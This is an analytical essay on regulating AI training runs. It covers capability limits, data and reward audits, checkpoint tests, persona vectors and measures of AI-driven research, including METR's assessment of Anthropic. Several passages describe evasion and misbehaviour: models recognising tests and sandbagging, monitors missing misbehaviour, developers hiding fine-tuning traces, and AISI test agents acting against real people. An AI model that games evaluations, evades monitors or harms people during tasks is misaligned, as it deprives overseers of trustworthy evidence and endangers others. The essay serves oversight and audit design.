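Limits on individual tests can distinguish run A from run B, but a compute threshold can't. Run B's hacking result exceeds the limit even at 15 points, the bottom of its range. Run A's result on AI research could be anywhere from 5 to 11 points, a range that spans the limit, so the rule has to either specify whether an uncertain result counts as a breach or require more testing.

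The weighted sum reverses the result. Run B scores lower than run A and passes, because its improvement in honesty offsets four points of hacking and its fall in biology offsets two more. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel in the sum, leaving a range of only 1.5 points either way. Run B is then below the limit of 6 even at the top of its range, while run A might be above it. The evaluator would confidently clear run B, which breached the hacking limit, and hold run A back for more tests.

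Raising the weight on hacking to 0.39 and shrinking the other weights in proportion would catch run B, but a legislator who knew in advance that hacking was the problem could have limited hacking directly.

Separate limits ignore combinations of capabilities. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and avoiding detection could be more dangerous than one that excels at only one of them. Evaluators should therefore publish the whole table, even if the law limits each row separately.

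### Auditing the data, rewards and tasks

An auditor can start before the run by reading the training data, the reward functions and the tasks the model will train on. If a reward function is a short program, a reversed reward would be obvious. A reward model is harder to inspect because it is itself a neural network, so the auditor would have to give it good and bad answers and check which it scores higher.

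Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give another reason for technical auditors to read training algorithms and datasets, which is to catch developers who distort their loss figures. The auditors could also train a model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Larsen and colleagues admit that some cases may be hard to judge, such as when a company switches from next-token prediction to a different training objective.

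Nobody can read a whole pretraining dataset. At 250 words a minute, a full-time reader gets through about 40 million tokens a year, so 10 trillion tokens would take one reader about 250,000 years. Auditors have to use software to flag suspicious documents, and then read a sample. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested is good evidence that software can find the relevant material and that removing it changes the model.

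The auditor also needs to know that the developer used the data it declared. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, containing the data, settings and saved weights. It would then have to show an inspector which declared run each fingerprint came from. Like other checks on chips, this would miss undeclared chips.

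Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed the checking step in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so they looked for evidence that takes less compute to check. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts it better than similar text it hasn't seen. If a developer claims to have trained on a document but the next saved copy of the model doesn't show this difference, the claim is doubtful. The developer also commits in advance to the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, so that it can't search afterwards for values that make a false transcript pass. These checks caught a wide range of cheating strategies, including all those known from earlier research.

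Spot checks of a training transcript are better at catching data that a developer falsely claims to have used than at catching a small amount it secretly adds. An inspector who reruns 300 randomly chosen segments has a 95% chance of catching at least one falsified segment if the developer falsified 1% of them, but only a 0.3% chance if it falsified one in 100,000. Small additions matter because fine-tuning on 6,000 bad examples can change a model's behaviour, and at 500 tokens each they would make up only 0.00003% of a 10-trillion-token run.

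Reruns also rarely match the original exactly, because different chips add numbers in different orders and round the results differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) solved this for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. They trained at higher precision than needed and recorded whether the original run rounded borderline numbers up or down. This gave identical results on three types of Nvidia chip for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a 100-billion-parameter model.

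An auditor can't learn everything about the effect of a training run's inputs, even from a perfect record of them. Training on answers that another AI model had judged harmless made Askin and colleagues' student model misaligned. Data audits work best for subjects that can be named in a rule, such as virology, and for rewards that plainly favour bad behaviour.

### Testing successive checkpoints

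A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Evaluators can run the same tests on checkpoints from the end of pretraining, several points in reinforcement learning and just before release, then calculate how much the score changed between each checkpoint and the next. If a dangerous ability jumps between two checkpoints, the developer can stop and examine what the model learned in between. Testing only at the end of training doesn't allow this.

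Anthropic runs one such series on each model it releases. Each model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing the original correctness checks. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are unusually easy to compare because the task and scoring stayed fixed, but they measure only one narrow skill and compare whole models instead of checkpoints within a run.

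Dangerous skills require more elaborate tests. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes simulations in which novices carry out a core sequence of steps from an attack, such as one with a biological weapon. Only some of them have access to the model. The difference in success rates between the two groups measures how much the model helps, which is closer to the real risk than a score on an exam. But a trial with people can take weeks, so a developer can't repeat it at every checkpoint. The developer could instead run quick automated tests at each checkpoint and hold a human trial when those scores rise.

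To measure honesty, evaluators put the model in situations where it knows the truth and has a reason to hide it, then count how often it misleads. To measure its ability to escape monitoring, they check how often a monitor catches the model when it does something it shouldn't. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own testing. A falling catch rate can therefore count as a change in the model even if its skills stay the same.

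These tests can cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in which AI agents had internet access and some took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. A rule requiring dangerous tests at every checkpoint would create more opportunities for such accidents.

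Interpreting the results also takes expert time. A final score shows little about which approaches an agent tried or whether a fault in the test held it back, and AI summaries of the records can be wrong. AISI's *Transect* (2026) introduces free software that turns a long record into a single report, with links to the original passages so reviewers can check the interpretation.

A single score can also mislead because performance can depend on inference compute. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models keep improving when they get more compute per task than they had in training. An evaluator who tests only with modest compute could report no change in a skill that would appear with ten times as much. Testing at several compute levels would show whether scores were still rising.

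### Looking at changes inside the model

Evaluators who have the weights can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. At each layer, these numbers form a long list, or vector. Researchers have found that some traits correspond to a direction in the space of these vectors, and moving the activations in that direction makes the trait stronger.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated the search for such directions in *Persona Vectors*. They gave an AI model a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The AI model wrote instructions that encouraged the trait, others that discouraged it, and questions likely to bring it out. The tested model then answered the questions under both sets of instructions. The persona vector, v, is the difference between the tested model's average activations under the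 two sets.

To measure what a training run changed, they compared the model's average activations, h, before and after training:

shift = (h after − h before) · v ÷ length of v

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and training moves the average activations from (1, 2) to (2, 4). The change is (1, 2), so the shift along v is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. A negative result would mean training had moved the model away from the trait. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

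Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on many datasets and measured three traits: evil, sycophancy and making up facts. The shift along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much the finished model showed that trait (0.76 to 0.97), but it also correlated with the other traits (0.34 to 0.86). A rule that limited each trait separately would therefore count some of the same change more than once.

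The method needs the weights but little computing, so an auditor could use it on many checkpoints. It could also reveal a change before it appears in the model's answers. Wang and colleagues compared activations in misaligned models and the originals, and found an internal feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and other text. In some mixtures of good and bad training data, this feature became more active while the ordinary misalignment test still detected no misalignment.

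Other comparisons don't need a named trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. When the difference was added back to the model's activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with these results worked out the subject of the training much better than agents that could only question the model. The method worked on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces. A developer could easily do this to evade detection, or might do it only to avoid damaging the model's other skills.

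A trait vector from one developer's model has no meaning in a model with a different design. Even within one model, a long run may change how the trait is represented, so that the old vector measures something slightly different. An auditor can find a new vector after the run, but then the two measurements are no longer on the same scale. The method also can't find a vector for a trait that instructions don't bring out, which could include a hidden tendency.

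If a law limited how far training could shift a model along a published trait vector, a developer could train the model to remove the shift without improving its behaviour. Trait vectors are therefore more useful if an auditor keeps some of them private and follows up any large shift with behavioural tests.

### How much AI research AI does

Some of the risk from a new model depends on how its developer uses it. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". That calls for also measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems and how well people oversee it.

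Anthropic published both for its own work in September 2026. 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, summarizes them. Anthropic grades each piece of AI research by how much of it Claude does. In August, Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. An AI judge assigns the grades, so outsiders would need to check the judge, perhaps with another company's model, and agree on a common method before comparing companies.

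About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitors covered 100% of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002%, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. These figures don't show whether the oversight worked, because a very low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed a lot. The proposed remedy is to publish how often the monitors catch known kinds of misbehaviour and to let independent testers try to get past them.

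According to the summary, the 12% in Anthropic's July compute figures was the share of compute for AI-led research that went to safety. EconoTimes had instead described it as AI's share of research.

Older indicators are easier to collect but harder to interpret. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

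Anthropic also tested judgement, which lines of code don't measure. It took 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people did badly, the scores can be used to compare models but can't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

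Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures and argue that none is enough alone. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-written work also rose, the gap would probably be growing, though neither measure alone would prove it. They consider staff surveys, headcounts and records of AI systems' permissions fairly easy to start with. Checking past work for errors that human reviewers missed would take the most effort.

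### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure the effect of AI on a company's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees and examined training compute, staffing, surveys and benchmark results for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

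The main public evidence is Anthropic's private version of Epoch AI's capability index. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The baseline also varies between accounts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the year to October 2026 with the previous 12 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) uses a baseline from March 2024 to October 2025.

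The estimate matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, sets a threshold for faster progress. The threshold is met if progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

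In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to determine whether the true figure was 1.97 or 2.03.

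AI's share of the speed-up is also disputed. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would give them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. For example, labour has an exponent of 0.55 in Greenblatt's formula, so if labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain measured in logarithms, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But if the company bought the compute because AI had improved, it would still be reasonable to credit AI with both contributions.

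The size of the effect on researchers depends on similar assumptions. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, because training compute also contributes. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent, the range is 3.5 to 7.4 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find, and notes that staff informally report about twelve times. So one company could truthfully report that AI had sped up its work by a factor of 2, 3 or 10, depending on whether it measured overall progress, algorithmic progress or labour productivity.

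Outsiders can't repeat the assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The access still made a difference because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone who saw only released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including recent internal models rules out that conclusion and raises the estimate to about 1.9.

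### Objections

A list of named abilities leaves out any ability that nobody thought to name, which is the best argument for keeping a limit on compute or general capability alongside a directional measure. Minder and colleagues' method also partly addresses this problem, because it can suggest what a run taught a model before anyone has chosen a test for it. Regulators could also reserve some of their testing for open-ended exploration and add any new abilities they find to the list.

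Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. In a 2025 study, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. If a training run taught a model to recognise tests, its score on a directional measure such as honesty could rise while its honesty stayed the same or fell. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with anonymised records of real use, but they can't be sure of removing every clue. On tests of skill, a model that recognises the test could instead do badly on purpose.

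Capability tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that MMLU scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. When two models both score about 90%, the difference between their scores is close to zero, however much their capabilities differ. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has the same problem measuring the skills that matter for AI research.

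A saturated test also stops providing reassurance. Developers justify releasing a model partly by showing that it fails tests it would have to pass to be dangerous. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicts that this argument will soon stop working. One of its suggestions is to test models on problems that nobody has solved. Those can't saturate in the usual way, but subtracting scores on them is a poor way to measure a training run's effect, because a model may solve none of them for a year and then several in a month.

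Each of these methods is limited by how much access the company allows. Behaviour tests need only ordinary access to the model, but data audits and trait vectors require files that companies guard closely, and METR's study depended on Anthropic's permission. California's SB 53 uses an approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. If those bodies have no legal right to the evidence, the company decides how much they can check.

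### Reporting, audits and binding limits

The measures differ in how much weight a rule can put on them today.

| Measure | Reporting | Audit | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of data, rewards and tasks | Yes, in summary | Yes | Only for named material |
| Proof that declared data produced the weights | No | Small models and sampled segments | No |
| Dangerous-skill tests on checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes, to trigger a pause or stricter safeguards |
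| Tests of honesty and monitoring | Yes | Yes, with unseen tests | No |
| Movement along trait directions | Voluntary | To decide where to test further | No |
| Share of AI research led by AI | Yes | After companies agree on definitions | No |
| Speed-up of AI research | Yes, with a range | Yes, with full access | No |

A report can include a rough number if it states the range and the method. Publishing some of the most useful figures would reveal too much to competitors, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect these in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals. Their examples include incidents in which an AI system worked against its developer, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and the share of research spending that goes to computing rather than staff.

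An audit can also use imperfect measures, because the auditor can follow up a strange result with other tests. A large shift along a sycophancy vector proves little alone, but it is a good reason to read the reward function and question the model at length. If the reward function and the model's answers also point to sycophancy, the auditor has three kinds of evidence that a developer would find hard to fake together.

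A binding limit needs a result that holds up even when a company could lose a great deal of money because of it. Tests of dangerous skills come closest to meeting this standard. They measure something a court could understand, and a rise of 18 points with an error of three would clearly breach a limit of 10. A rule could require the developer to pause training at that checkpoint until an outside evaluator had repeated the test and examined the model. Smaller rises would lead to more testing before anyone stopped the run. The regulator would have to replace each test before models reached the maximum score.
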